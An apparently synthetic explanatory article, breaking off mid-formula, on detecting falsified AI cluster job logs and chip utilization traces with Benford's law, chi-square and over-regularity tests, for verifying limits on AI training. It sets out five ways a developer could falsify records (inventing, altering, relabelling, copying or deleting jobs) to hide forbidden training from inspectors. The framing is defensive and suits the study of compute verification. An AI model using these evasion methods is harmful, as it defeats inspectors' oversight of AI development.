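# Detecting fabricated AI cluster logs with statistical tests

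## What do a cluster's records contain, and how could they be falsified?

Investigators can use statistical tests on the numbers in a record to judge whether the events it describes took place. Such tests have exposed invented scientific results, company accounts and trading records. They could in principle also be applied to the records of an AI cluster, a set of connected machines whose specialised chips train and run AI models. Two kinds of record describe what a cluster does. The scheduler, software such as Slurm that queues jobs and assigns them to machines, keeps a *job log*. This is a table with one row per job, giving its user, size, outcome, and submission, start and end times. Monitoring software collects a *utilization trace* for each chip, which consists of regular readings of how busy the chip is, often with its power draw, memory use and temperature.

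If a developer agreed to limit its AI research or training, inspectors could use its cluster's records as evidence of whether it complied. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance. One would require developers to keep auditable records of their work, including the jobs they run, and to hand over selected parts on request. Scher considers this easier to introduce than full-time auditors inside a company, but weaker as evidence. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors access to the records of the facilities they visit.

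Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party under inspection the Prover and the inspecting body the Verifier. The Prover would declare how it used its chips, including figures on hardware utilization. For the clusters it knows about, the Verifier would then check that the declared work took place as described and that no large job is missing from the declaration. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the second check in chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Operators would keep a registry of everything their chips run, and inspectors would verify the entries and check whether enough chip-hours remained for a violation. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If genuine declared jobs account for 690,000 of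 them, a hidden project could have used at most 30,000.

Cloud companies could face a similar audit. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe one in which the provider uses allocation logs, billing records and, where it has them, utilization or power readings to work out how much arithmetic each customer has done:

compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

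The provider then compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. Every factor except the peak speed comes from the records, so a false entry changes the answer proportionally.

All these schemes share a weakness. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that a developer who gives inspectors access to its information systems may manipulate the contents, filter what goes in, or keep the real information in a secret parallel system. Site visits help only in part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Visitors can also be shown fake hardware. Avellar and Grunewald recount the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly set out non-working replicas with manufacturer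 labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers already shipped illegally to China. Inspectors would therefore still mostly be reading files from the developer's own machines. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss chips that securely report their own use. These would give inspectors a record that the developer could not easily edit, but they still need research on tamper resistance.

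### The job log and the utilization trace

The following four rows are invented, but their layout follows a real job log. All the times fall on the same day.

| Job ID | User | Job name | Chips | Time limit | Submitted | Started | Ended | State | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48210 | mchen | eval_v3 | 8 | 4 h | 09:14:07 | 09:14:09 | 10:02:51 | COMPLETED | 0 |
| 48211 | rpatel | serve_test | 64 | 12 h | 09:15:32 | 11:40:18 | 23:40:41 | TIMEOUT | 0 |
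| 48212 | rpatel | filter_data | 16 | 24 h | 10:05:44 | 10:05:46 | 10:06:19 | FAILED | 1 |
| 48213 | jlind | finetune_support | 128 | 24 h | 10:20:03 | 12:31:55 | 21:07:12 | COMPLETED | 0 |

The user types the job name, the number of chips and the time limit, usually in a short script. The name does not have to describe the work. The user field comes from the login, and the scheduler fills in the rest. It assigns the job a number at submission, records when the job joined the queue, when it got its machines and when it released them, and enters a final state. COMPLETED means the program finished normally, FAILED means it stopped with an error, and TIMEOUT means the scheduler stopped it for exceeding its time limit. The exit code is a number the program returns when it ends, by convention 0 for success.

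Real logs have more fields than this. LLNL, a United States national laboratory, lists 58 fields in its manual page for Slurm's accounting command, including the job's account, its priority and the names of the machines it ran on. Real logs are also less tidy, because a job may consist of several steps and Slurm may therefore write more than one record for it, according to Old Dominion University's *Slurm accounting* (2019).

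Job 48213 held 128 chips for 8 hours, 35 minutes and 17 seconds, or about 1,099 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and runs at 40% of that peak, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. That is enough for serious research, so a forbidden experiment could appear in the log as one ordinary row. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less than about 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

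Here are ten seconds from the trace of one chip in that job, with a reading every two seconds:

| Time | Utilization (%) | Memory used (MiB) | Power (W) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20:00 | 100 | 71,304 | 668 | 63 |
| 14:20:02 | 100 | 71,304 | 681 | 64 |
| 14:20:04 | 97 | 71,304 | 612 | 63 |
| 14:20:06 | 41 | 71,304 | 297 | 61 |
| 14:20:08 | 100 | 71,304 | 655 | 62 |

Sensors measure the power and the temperature. Software that comes with the chip supplies the other two columns, the first of which, utilization, is easy to misread. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel, a program running on the chip, was executing. A reading of 100 thus means that the chip was never idle during that period, though it may have done only a small part of the arithmetic it is capable of. In the compute formula,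 utilization instead means the share of peak speed actually reached, which Baker and colleagues put at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, so these five readings cover at most half of the ten seconds. Many traces are sparser still, because the monitoring tool from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, reports every five seconds by default.

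Someone who controls the cluster can falsify any of these fields. An administrator can edit a start time as easily as a job name, and can edit a temperature once the sensor has delivered it. Baker and colleagues observe that anyone who could trust the chips' own performance counters would not need external sensors. A field's origin still matters because a forger must imitate a person's habits in fields that people fill in, a program's rules in fields that software generates, and the physics of a hot chip in the trace.

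### Five kinds of falsification

A *fabricated* record describes something that never happened. A *falsified* record is any record that someone has made false. Suppose a developer has run a forbidden training job on 128 chips for a week, using 21,504 chip-hours, and must hand over its records for the month. It has five options, which it could combine.

**Inventing jobs** means writing rows and matching traces for permitted work that never ran, so that the 21,504 hours that would otherwise be unaccounted for appear to have gone to something harmless.

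**Altering values** makes a real job look smaller. Changing the recorded chip count from 128 to 64 halves the compute the formula gives and may bring the job under a legal threshold. The other 64 chips then appear idle for a week, unless the developer also fabricates records of work for them.

**Relabelling** passes off a forbidden job as a permitted one by changing its name, user or declared purpose. The chip-hours, electricity and bills still agree with one another, but the new label may be implausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A developer who plans ahead can also disguise the job itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that someone might accept 20% slower training to make it look like inference (running an already trained model), in which case the trace would accurately record the disguised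 job.

**Copying old records** serves the same purpose as inventing them but takes less effort. The developer takes rows or traces from an earlier month, gives them new dates and job numbers, and substitutes them for the forbidden job's records. The numbers look realistic because a real machine produced them. Repetition might reveal the copying, but repeated job numbers alone prove little. According to Debian's Slurm manual page, the same number can refer to different jobs after the numbering is reset, and the submission time distinguishes them.

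**Deleting rows** removes the job and makes the chips appear idle. The developer may hope that inspectors accept the idleness or never count the hours. To hide the job fully, the developer must also delete any other records of it. Documentation from SchedMD, the company that makes Slurm, describes job completion data as an alternative source to the accounting database, available if the administrator has enabled it. Billing records may also preserve the job.

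Most statistical tests for fraud are designed to detect invented numbers. They compare the numbers in a data set with the pattern that genuine numbers of that kind follow, and they work when the invented numbers don't fit it. Relabelled and copied rows contain genuine numbers, as do the rows left after a deletion. Alteration does put false values into the log, but perhaps very few. Changing 20 rows out of 50,000 shifts the frequency of any digit by at most 0.04 percentage points, which is usually less than the variation from chance alone. To detect relabelling, copying, deletion and alteration, inspectors need to compare rows with each other, or compare the log with something outside it. For example, the draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for re-running declared jobs.

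### How a statistical test works

Suppose inspectors suspect that someone typed in the end times of 100 jobs by hand. They count how often each digit from 0 to 9 appears as the last digit of the seconds, which is 1 for a job that ended at 10:02:51.

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 12 | 7 |
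| Expected | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A *distribution* describes how often each possible value occurs. If jobs are equally likely to end on any second, the distribution of last digits is flat, and each digit should appear about ten times in 100 records. This assumption of equal likelihood is the *null hypothesis*, the account of the data that the inspectors test. The test fails if the null hypothesis doesn't describe genuine records. For example, a genuine log full of tasks that run on a timer could have uneven last digits.

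The *chi-square statistic* measures how far the observed counts lie from the expected ones. For each digit, subtract the expected count E from the observed count O, square the difference and divide by E; then add the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The digit 7 contributes (17 − 10)²/10 = 4.9, and all ten digits together give 14.2. A statistic above zero is normal, since a genuine log will almost never contain exactly ten of each digit. The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.115, so roughly one genuine log in nine would look at least this uneven. The p-value is not the probability that the log is genuine, which also depends on how common falsification is.

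Investigators usually choose a threshold before they test a log. If they flag every log with a p-value below 0.05, which in this example means a statistic above 16.9, they will wrongly flag 5% of genuine logs, a share called the *false positive rate*. The log in the table would pass. If it had 200 jobs and every count were doubled, the statistic would double to 28.4 and the p-value would drop to about 0.0008. The digits would appear in the same proportions, but chance is much less likely to produce proportions that uneven in a longer log.

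The *detection rate* (or statistical power) is the share of falsified data sets that the test flags. It depends on how the forger produces the digits. If they come from a random number generator, they follow the flat distribution, and the test flags only 5% of the forged logs, the same share as for genuine ones. If the forger types the digits by hand and uses 0 and 5 half as often as they would occur by chance, the test flags about 35% of logs with 100 jobs and about 97% of logs with 400.

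A stricter threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the detection rate. For the same hand-typing forger and 100 jobs, a false positive rate of 1% lowers the detection rate to about 16%, while a rate of 10% raises it to about 48%. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The *area under the curve* is the probability that a randomly chosen falsified log gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one. It is 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance, 1 for a test that separates the two perfectly, and about 0.8 in this example.

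These figures can be calculated only because the example specifies how genuine digits behave and how the forger chooses false ones. With a real cluster, investigators would have to estimate both. To estimate how genuine digits behave, they need *reference data*, which are records they believe to be genuine, from the same site or a similar one. To estimate how a forger chooses digits, they need logs they know to be false.

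## How does Benford's law work, and when does it apply?

Benford's law is a rule about the leading digit of a number, meaning its first digit other than zero: 2 for 2,922 and 4 for 0.0047. In many data sets the leading digit d occurs with frequency

P(d) = log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/d)

| Leading digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (%) | 30.10 | 17.61 | 12.49 | 9.69 | 7.92 | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.12 | 4.58 |

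Numbers that follow Benford's law start with 1 more than six times as often as they start with 9. Fraud investigators like the law because it gives them a null hypothesis in advance. If genuine job durations followed it, inspectors could test a job log without first collecting reference data.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb published the rule in 1881. Before calculators, people looked up logarithms in printed tables, and the pages for numbers beginning with 1 or 2 wore out much faster than those for 8 or 9. According to *Towards A Better Understanding of the Leading Digits Phenomena*, this wear may have led Newcomb to the pattern. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938 and checked it against numbers from many sources, including river areas, populations and newspaper articles. Hill (1995) gave a general statistical explanation in *A Statistical Derivation of the Significant-Digit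 Law*. Suppose someone picks many distributions at random, in an unbiased way, and draws a sample from each. Hill proved that the leading digits of the pooled numbers converge to Benford's law, even if none of the distributions follows it.

### Why low digits lead

Any positive number can be written as a power of ten multiplied by a number that is at least 1 and less than 10, called its *significand*. Job 48210 in the example log ran for 2,922 seconds, or 2.922 × 10<sup>3</sup>, so its significand is 2.922. The base-10 logarithm of 2,922 is 3.466. The whole part, 3, is the power of ten, and the fractional part, 0.466, is the logarithm of the significand. The leading digit is 2 because 0.466 lies between log<sub>10</sub> 2 (0.301) and log<sub>10</sub> 3 (0.477).

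Each leading digit d has such an interval, from log<sub>10</sub> d to log<sub>10</sub>(d + 1). Its width is log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/d), which is the digit's frequency under Benford's law. If the fractional parts are uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of numbers in each interval equals the interval's width, so the law holds for leading digits. *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (Berger and Hill, 2019) explains that the full law, which also covers later digits, holds if and only if the fractional parts are uniform.

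What would make them uniform? Dümbgen and Leuenberger (2007), in *Explicit Bounds for the Approximation Error in Benford's Law*, work with the distribution of the logarithms. Imagine drawing this distribution for job durations, cutting the drawing at every whole number and stacking the pieces. One piece holds the jobs that lasted from 10 to 100 seconds, the next those from 100 to 1,000 seconds, and so on. If f is the density of the logarithms, the density of the fractional part at x is the total height of the stack there:

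g(x) = Σ f(z + x), summed over all whole numbers z

If the distribution is smooth and wide, some pieces slope up and others slope down, so the slopes nearly cancel when the pieces are stacked. A narrow distribution lies mostly within one or two pieces, so its peak remains after stacking.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, makes this easy to calculate. Let s be the standard deviation of log<sub>10</sub> duration. Expanding g(x) as a Fourier series shows that its largest departure from a flat density is about

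2 · exp(−2π²s²)

Statisticians usually quote the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, which is 2.303 times s. The table gives three examples, with the share of leading 1s for two median durations.

| Standard deviation of natural-log duration | Middle 95% of jobs if the median is 1 hour | Largest departure from a flat density | Leading 1s, median 1 hour | Leading 1s, median 1,400 seconds |
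|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 minutes to 2.7 hours | 79% | 13.5% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 8 minutes to 7.1 hours | 5% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 71 seconds to 50 hours | under 0.0001% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

The median largely determines the leading digits in the narrowest case and has no visible effect on them in the widest. Its effect fades abruptly as s grows because s is squared inside an exponential. Once s reaches 1, Dümbgen and Leuenberger's bounds guarantee that the probability of any leading digit is within two parts in ten million of the law's value.

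Other distributions need more spread or fit the law less well. If a running job is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already run, its duration has an exponential distribution. The leading-digit frequencies then stay within about three percentage points of the law, a result that *First digit law from Laplace transform* (2019) credits to Engel and Leuenberger. A three-point error in the frequency of leading 1s alone would add about 30 to the chi-square statistic for 10,000 jobs, enough to fail the test. The Weibull distribution generalises the exponential with a shape parameter, and values below 1 give a wider mixture of short and long jobs. For a shape of 0.5, Dümbgen and Leuenberger bound the relative error at 0.7%.

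### When to expect the law

Data can follow Benford's law without spanning several orders of magnitude. The contrary claim often appears in guides to the law, and Berger and Hill list it among the common errors. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, then 10<sup>U</sup> stays between 1 and 10 but follows the law exactly. For an investigator, it is more dangerous to assume that wide, smooth data must follow the law. If durations were equally likely to take any value from zero to a million seconds, each digit from 1 to 9 would lead 11.1% of the time. Widening the range doesn't help, because for any uniform distribution of positive values, the share of significands below some cut-off differs from the law's by at least 13.4 percentage points.

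How the values arise is a better guide to whether the law applies. Berger and Hill show that the product of independent random values from one continuous distribution approaches Benford's law as the number of factors grows, while sums of such values don't if their variance is finite. The duration of a training job is roughly the number of steps times the time per step, which is some reason to expect a wide spread of logarithms. But this product has few factors, and users often choose them from a short list of round numbers.

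Hill's theorem suggests that a job log might follow Benford's law because it pools the work of many users and projects, but only if the pooled distributions are "unbiased", meaning that their average favours no particular unit of measurement. All the jobs on a cluster run under the same scheduler and limits, so their distributions may share features that pooling won't remove. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule of thumb for customs data, under which a trader's declared values should follow the law only if the number of different goods is at least a fifth of the number of transactions. A cluster that runs the same evaluation thousands of times is like a trader with one product, so its log may not follow the law.

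Most of the other fields in a cluster's records are unsuitable. Job numbers usually run consecutively, and consecutive integers don't follow the law. The temperatures in the example trace all begin with 6. Chip counts are often powers of two, and although the infinite sequence of powers of two follows the law, none from 1 to 1,024 begins with 7 or 9. That leaves durations, queue waiting times and chip-hours. Chip-hours would follow the law if durations did and job size were independent of duration, because multiplying a Benford variable by any independent positive variable gives another Benford variable. On a real cluster, however, job size and duration may well be related.

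### The test statistics

To test leading digits, investigators can compare the observed counts with those expected under Benford's law, using the *chi-square statistic* from the last-digit example. Among 10,000 job durations, about 3,010 should begin with 1 and about 458 with 9. For data that follow the law, the statistic averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 in 5% of cases.

The *mean absolute deviation* (MAD) measures the size of the departure directly. If p<sub>d</sub> is the observed share of leading digit d, then

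MAD = (1/9) Σ |p<sub>d</sub> − P(d)|

Mark Nigrini, who popularised Benford's law among accountants, proposed fixed limits for the mean absolute deviation (MAD), with a first-digit MAD above 0.015 counting as nonconformity. He wanted a test that didn't depend on the number of records. Cerqueti and Lupi (2022), in *Severe Testing of Benford's Law*, show that the MAD does depend on it, because the MAD produced by chance alone shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. By their formula, 100 durations drawn from a perfect Benford distribution have an average MAD of about 0.023, so most such logs would fail Nigrini's test. With 10,000 durations the average is 0.0023, and a log that departs fairly far from Benford's law could pass. Cerqueti and Lupi therefore subtract the average MAD expected from chance and use the excess.

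Both statistics treat significands of 1.01 and 1.99 alike. Barabesi and colleagues point out that a first-digit test checks a weaker hypothesis than the full law, since the leading digits can have the right frequencies while the rest of the significand does not. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* and *Kuiper* statistics use the whole significand. To calculate them, sort the fractional parts of the n logarithms as u<sub>1</sub> ≤ … ≤ u<sub>n</sub> and find

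A = max(i/n − u<sub>i</sub>) and B = max(u<sub>i</sub> − (i − 1)/n)

A is the largest amount by which the observed cumulative share exceeds the share Benford's law predicts, and B is the largest amount by which it falls below that prediction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the larger of A and B, and the Kuiper statistic is their sum.

For the four jobs in the example log, the sorted fractional parts are 0.466, 0.490, 0.519 and 0.636. These give A = 0.364 and B = 0.466, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.466 and the Kuiper statistic is 0.830. Four jobs are far too few to judge whether a log is fabricated, but they show that changing the unit can affect one statistic and not the other. Converting the durations from seconds to hours changes the leading digits from 2, 3, 3 and 4 to 8, 8, 9 and 1, and raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to 0.659, while Kuiper's stays at 0.830. Data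 that follow the law in one unit also follow it in any other, but a finite sample can pass a first-digit test in seconds and fail it in hours. Investigators who use any statistic except Kuiper's should therefore choose the unit before they look at the log.

The law also gives frequencies for later digits. The second digit equals d with probability

Σ log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k from 1 to 9

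Under Benford's law, the expected frequency of the second digit falls from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9. For the third digit it falls only from 10.2% to 9.8%, and for the fourth it is almost flat. With ten possible digits, the 5% cutoff for chi-square is 16.9. Short jobs contribute little to tests of these later digits. For example, job 48212 failed after 33 seconds, so its duration has no third digit in a log that records whole seconds.

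### Why the first digit may be the wrong one to test

A forger can come close to Benford's law without knowing the law. In *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data* (2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2007), Diekmann asked students at the University of Berne to invent regression coefficients that supported the claim that higher unemployment benefits lengthen unemployment. A regression coefficient estimates how much one quantity changes with another. In the largest of three experiments, 14 students wrote 882 coefficients of up to four digits each. Diekmann compared each student's digits with the law, using a chi-square test with a 5% threshold.

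| Digit tested | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students flagged, out of 14 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

The students' fabricated coefficients tended to have low leading digits, as genuine coefficients do, and for most students only the later digits revealed the fabrication. Diekmann concluded that tests of scientific data should concentrate on the second digit and beyond.

The argument also depends on genuine coefficients following the law, and the evidence for this is mixed. In about 1,000 coefficients from the *American Journal of Sociology*, the leading digits fitted well. A second sample of 1,457 from the same journal failed the first-digit test, mainly because 10.1% of them began with 5 where the law predicts 7.9%, although the second digits fitted. The means, standard deviations and correlations that Diekmann collected from the journal fitted much worse, so the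 law would have been the wrong null hypothesis for testing them, however honest the researchers.

The detection rates are rough as well. Three of the 14 students wrote fewer than 30 coefficients, but a sample needs at least 110 numbers for every leading digit to have an expected count of five, the minimum that Cerqueti and Lupi adopt. The genuine coefficients were pooled from many articles, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag one honest author. Diekmann later became more sceptical, and in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection* (2010) he and Jann called it very doubtful that the law can separate manipulated estimates from genuine ones.

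There is a further reason not to apply Diekmann's advice directly to durations in a job log. A forger who types times by hand enters a start and an end, and the duration is the difference between them. Suppose the forger uses 0 and 5 as last digits half as often as they would occur by chance, as in the last-digit example. If the two times are typed independently, the last digit of the duration in seconds is 0 or 5 with probability 10.6% each, and any other digit with probability 9.8% each, so the subtraction hides nearly all of the habit. Investigators would need about 64 times as many durations as end times to reach the same detection rate, so they should test the digits that the forger typed.

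### How a genuine log can fail

Suppose that a cluster's durations would follow Benford's law perfectly, except that 5% of its jobs reach a 24-hour limit and the scheduler stops them. Each of these jobs lasts about 86,400 seconds. The share of leading 8s rises from 5.1% to

0.95 × 5.1% + 5% = 9.9%

With 10,000 jobs, the chi-square statistic for the first digit is about 460, against a cutoff of 15.5, even though nobody has falsified anything. The log also fails on the second digit, with a statistic of about 240 against a cutoff of 16.9, because all the jobs at the time limit have a 6 there. In minutes, the limit becomes 1,440, so these jobs add to the leading 1s, where they stand out less. The first-digit statistic drops to about 58, but the log still fails.

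Investigators could use the state field to leave out jobs that timed out. This would remove the spike but not the whole effect of the limit, because the log would still contain no durations above 24 hours. For lognormal durations with a median of one hour and a natural-log standard deviation of 2, the widest case in the table above, the limit cuts off 5.6% of jobs. Among the rest, the share of leading 1s is 29.0% instead of 30.1%. With 10,000 remaining jobs, this and the smaller shifts in the other digits raise the average chi-square statistic from 8 to about 20. Upper limits also distort later digits. *Benford or not Benford* (2018) models whole numbers drawn below a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 212, the second digit is 9 in 7.6% of draws, compared with 8.5% under Benford's law.

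A log can also fail because it is long, since chi-square grows with the number of jobs, as in the last-digit example. If every digit's share is off by 1% of its expected value (leading 1s might make up 30.4% instead of 30.1%), the statistic rises by 0.0001 for each job in the log. That adds 1 to the statistic for a log of 10,000 jobs, which the test will rarely detect, but 100 for a log of a million jobs, which the test will almost always reject. No real process follows Benford's law exactly, so any genuine log will fail if it is long enough.

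Real data sets show the same effect. Cerqueti and Lupi re-examined six that another researcher, Kossovsky, considered excellent examples of the law, although chi-square had rejected them all on the first digit. One contained the times in seconds between 19,451 earthquakes, with a chi-square of 53 and a MAD of 0.0048. Another contained 967,152 expenses of the state of Oklahoma, with a chi-square of 956 but a MAD of only 0.0025, a sixth of Nigrini's limit. Cerqueti and Lupi agreed that none of the first-digit departures was large enough to matter. However, the first two digits of the expenses favoured round values such as 10, 15, 20 and 25. On Nigrini's scale, even this was marginally acceptable, which Cerqueti and Lupi call totally misleading. An average over 90 pairs of digits can be small even when a few pairs are far from the law's prediction, so investigators should also check which digits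 cause the departure.

Cerqueti and Lupi propose asking how large a departure from Benford's law the data firmly support, then judging whether a departure of that size matters. The p-value doesn't measure whether it matters. For a cluster, the natural comparison is with reference data. If leading 8s make up between 8% and 11% of durations in genuine months at the same site, a suspect month with 9.9% is unremarkable, even if its p-value under Benford's law is close to zero. A month with 5.1% would match the law but still need an explanation. The operators may have raised the time limit, users may have run shorter jobs that month, or someone may have invented the rows without accounting for jobs that time out.

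## How do investigators recognise data that are too regular?

A forger can give invented numbers the right average and still get their variation wrong. When people imagine four coin tosses, they almost never imagine four heads or four tails, although real coins give one or the other 12.5% of the time. Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, attributes this to belief in the "law of small numbers", the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's name for the assumption that even a small sample closely resembles its population. People who invent data therefore tend to leave out the extreme values, repeats and clusters that chance produces.

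Suppose that an average of ten jobs fail on a cluster each day, independently of each other. The daily count then has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, and in a 30-day month it should fall below 7 or rise above 13 on about eight days. A forger might write 9, 11, 10, 8, 12 and never leave the range from 7 to 13. By chance, only about one month in 10,000 would stay within that range. If genuine failures come in bursts, for example because one broken machine stops many jobs, such a month is even less likely.

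### Results that fit a theory too well

Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, published his experiments on peas in 1866, and his theory predicts exact ratios for their results. In one experiment, three quarters of 7,324 seeds, or 5,493, should have been round, and Mendel reported 5,474. The difference is 19, when chance alone would typically produce one of about 37. One result this close means little, but in 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher added up the chi-square statistics for all the experiments. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (Pires and Branco, 2010) reproduces his results.

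| Experiments | Expected chi-square | Observed chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 |
| Two traits | 8 | 2.81 |
| Composition of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 |
| Three traits | 26 | 15.32 |
| Variation between plants | 20 | 12.49 |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 |

The expected value of chi-square equals its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent comparisons in the data. Investigators usually look for a chi-square that is too large, but Fisher noticed that every one of Mendel's was too small. He calculated that a total of 41.6 or less has a probability of 7 in 100,000 if Mendel's theory is correct and Mendel reported everything he saw. When Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times, they got a probability of about 2 in 100,000. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of the data, and suggested that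 an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have deceived him.

At least 50 papers on the accusation appeared between 1964 and 2007. Mendel's defenders suggested that he stopped counting when the numbers looked right, or discarded plants that he thought stray pollen had contaminated. Pires and Branco propose that he repeated the experiments that fitted badly and reported the better of the two results. Let α be the p-value below which he would repeat an experiment. Normally, when a theory is true, a p-value falls below x with probability x. Under this rule the probability becomes

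x² if x ≤ α, and (1 + α)x − α if x > α

The square appears because Mendel would report a poor result only if both attempts gave one. The value of α that fits his data best is 0.2, which would mean repeating one experiment in five. A total as low as his then has a probability of about 34%. However, the estimate of α is imprecise, and at 0.094, the lower end of its 90% confidence interval, the probability is only 1.4%. Mendel wrote that he repeated one experiment, whose p-value was 0.157, but he reported both results. Selective repetition is therefore a plausible explanation but not an established one. In other investigations too, genuine measurements can fit too well if someone chooses which ones to report.

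In a job log, this test would suit the state field, provided that reference data show what share of jobs should fail.

### Groups that are too similar

Few fields have a theory that predicts exact values, as Mendel's did. Investigators can still compare groups within a data set, because chance should make them differ. Simonsohn exposed two social psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters, by comparing the averages and standard deviations in their published papers.

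Sanna's paper claimed that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, 45 participants stood on a theatre stage, in the orchestra pit or at ground level, then poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. The three groups poured very different amounts, but the standard deviations were almost the same:

| Group (15 people each) | Mean (g) | Standard deviation (g) |
|---|---|---|
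| Stage | 39.74 | 25.09 |
| Orchestra pit | 85.74 | 24.58 |
| Ground level | 65.73 | 25.65 |

A standard deviation calculated from a sample is itself subject to chance. For a bell-shaped distribution its standard error is roughly

standard deviation / √(2n)

which for groups of 15 comes to 4.6 g. The three values in the table differ by only 0.54 g (their own standard deviation), about 12% of that. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, assuming that the true spread was identical in all three groups. This assumption favoured Sanna, since any real difference in spread would have made the samples differ more. Even so, only 1.3% of the simulations gave standard deviations as similar as Sanna's. That is weak evidence for an accusation of fraud, but the paper's other two experiments had the same peculiarity, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers matched all three together.

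The low probability is weaker evidence than it appears, because Simonsohn chose the test after noticing the similarity, and anyone who checks enough papers for enough oddities will find a rare one. He therefore applied the same measure to other work. In each of 17 sets of conditions from Sanna's papers, the standard deviations differed by 25% of a standard error or less. The same was true of only four of 39 sets by other psychologists, so a 25% threshold applied to one experiment at a time would wrongly flag about a tenth of ordinary experiments.

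In the Smeesters case, the group averages were too similar. Smeesters and a colleague gave a 20-question quiz to 169 people in 12 groups, and predicted high scores for six groups and low scores for the other six. The low groups averaged 9.07, 9.43, 9.43, 9.56, 9.64 and 9.78. With about 14 people in a group, chance alone should give these averages a standard deviation of about 0.75, but it was 0.24. The high groups' averages were just as close together. Of 100,000 simulations, 21 produced averages this similar.

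When Smeesters sent the individual scores, Simonsohn could also test them for the law of small numbers. One group's scores were 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 14 and 15. No score occurred more than three times in any of the 12 groups. Simonsohn drew 100,000 sets of new samples at random from the data themselves, a method called *bootstrapping*, and found that 21 sets had so few repeats. Bootstrapping doesn't assume a bell curve, so it would suit heavy-tailed data such as job durations better than the first simulations would.

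Smeesters told his university, Erasmus, that he had excluded participants who failed an attention check. According to Discover, the university's investigators found the results of two of his papers highly unlikely, he couldn't produce the raw data behind them, and he resigned in June 2012. Sanna also resigned after an investigation.

Simonsohn (2014), in *Fake Data*, explains why similar odds of the data arising by chance are enough to conclude that Smeesters fabricated data but leave doubt about Mendel. Mendel wanted his counts to match a prediction, so selecting favourable results would have made them fit better. Smeesters needed the low groups to score below the high groups, but had no reason to want the averages within either set to be close together. Dropping inconvenient participants would have pushed those averages apart. An innocent explanation can account for suspicious data only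 if it would change them in the direction that investigators observed.

On a cluster, inspectors could make the same comparison with the durations of jobs that recur each week. The spread of those durations should differ from one week to the next.

### Baseline tables that are too alike or too different

A randomised medical trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. Its report usually includes a baseline table, which lists each group's average age, weight and other characteristics before treatment. These averages should differ between groups by about as much as chance would produce. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* (2023) describes researchers who invented trials and made the groups very similar so that the table would pass peer review, but the similarity later exposed them. Others made the groups too different, probably because they didn't know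 how much variation to expect.

The British anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a test for both errors. For each characteristic, he calculates a p-value for the difference between the groups. A value near 0 means that they differ surprisingly much, and a value near 1 that they are surprisingly alike. He then converts the p-values of all k characteristics into z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve, and combines them:

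Z = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>k</sub>) / √k

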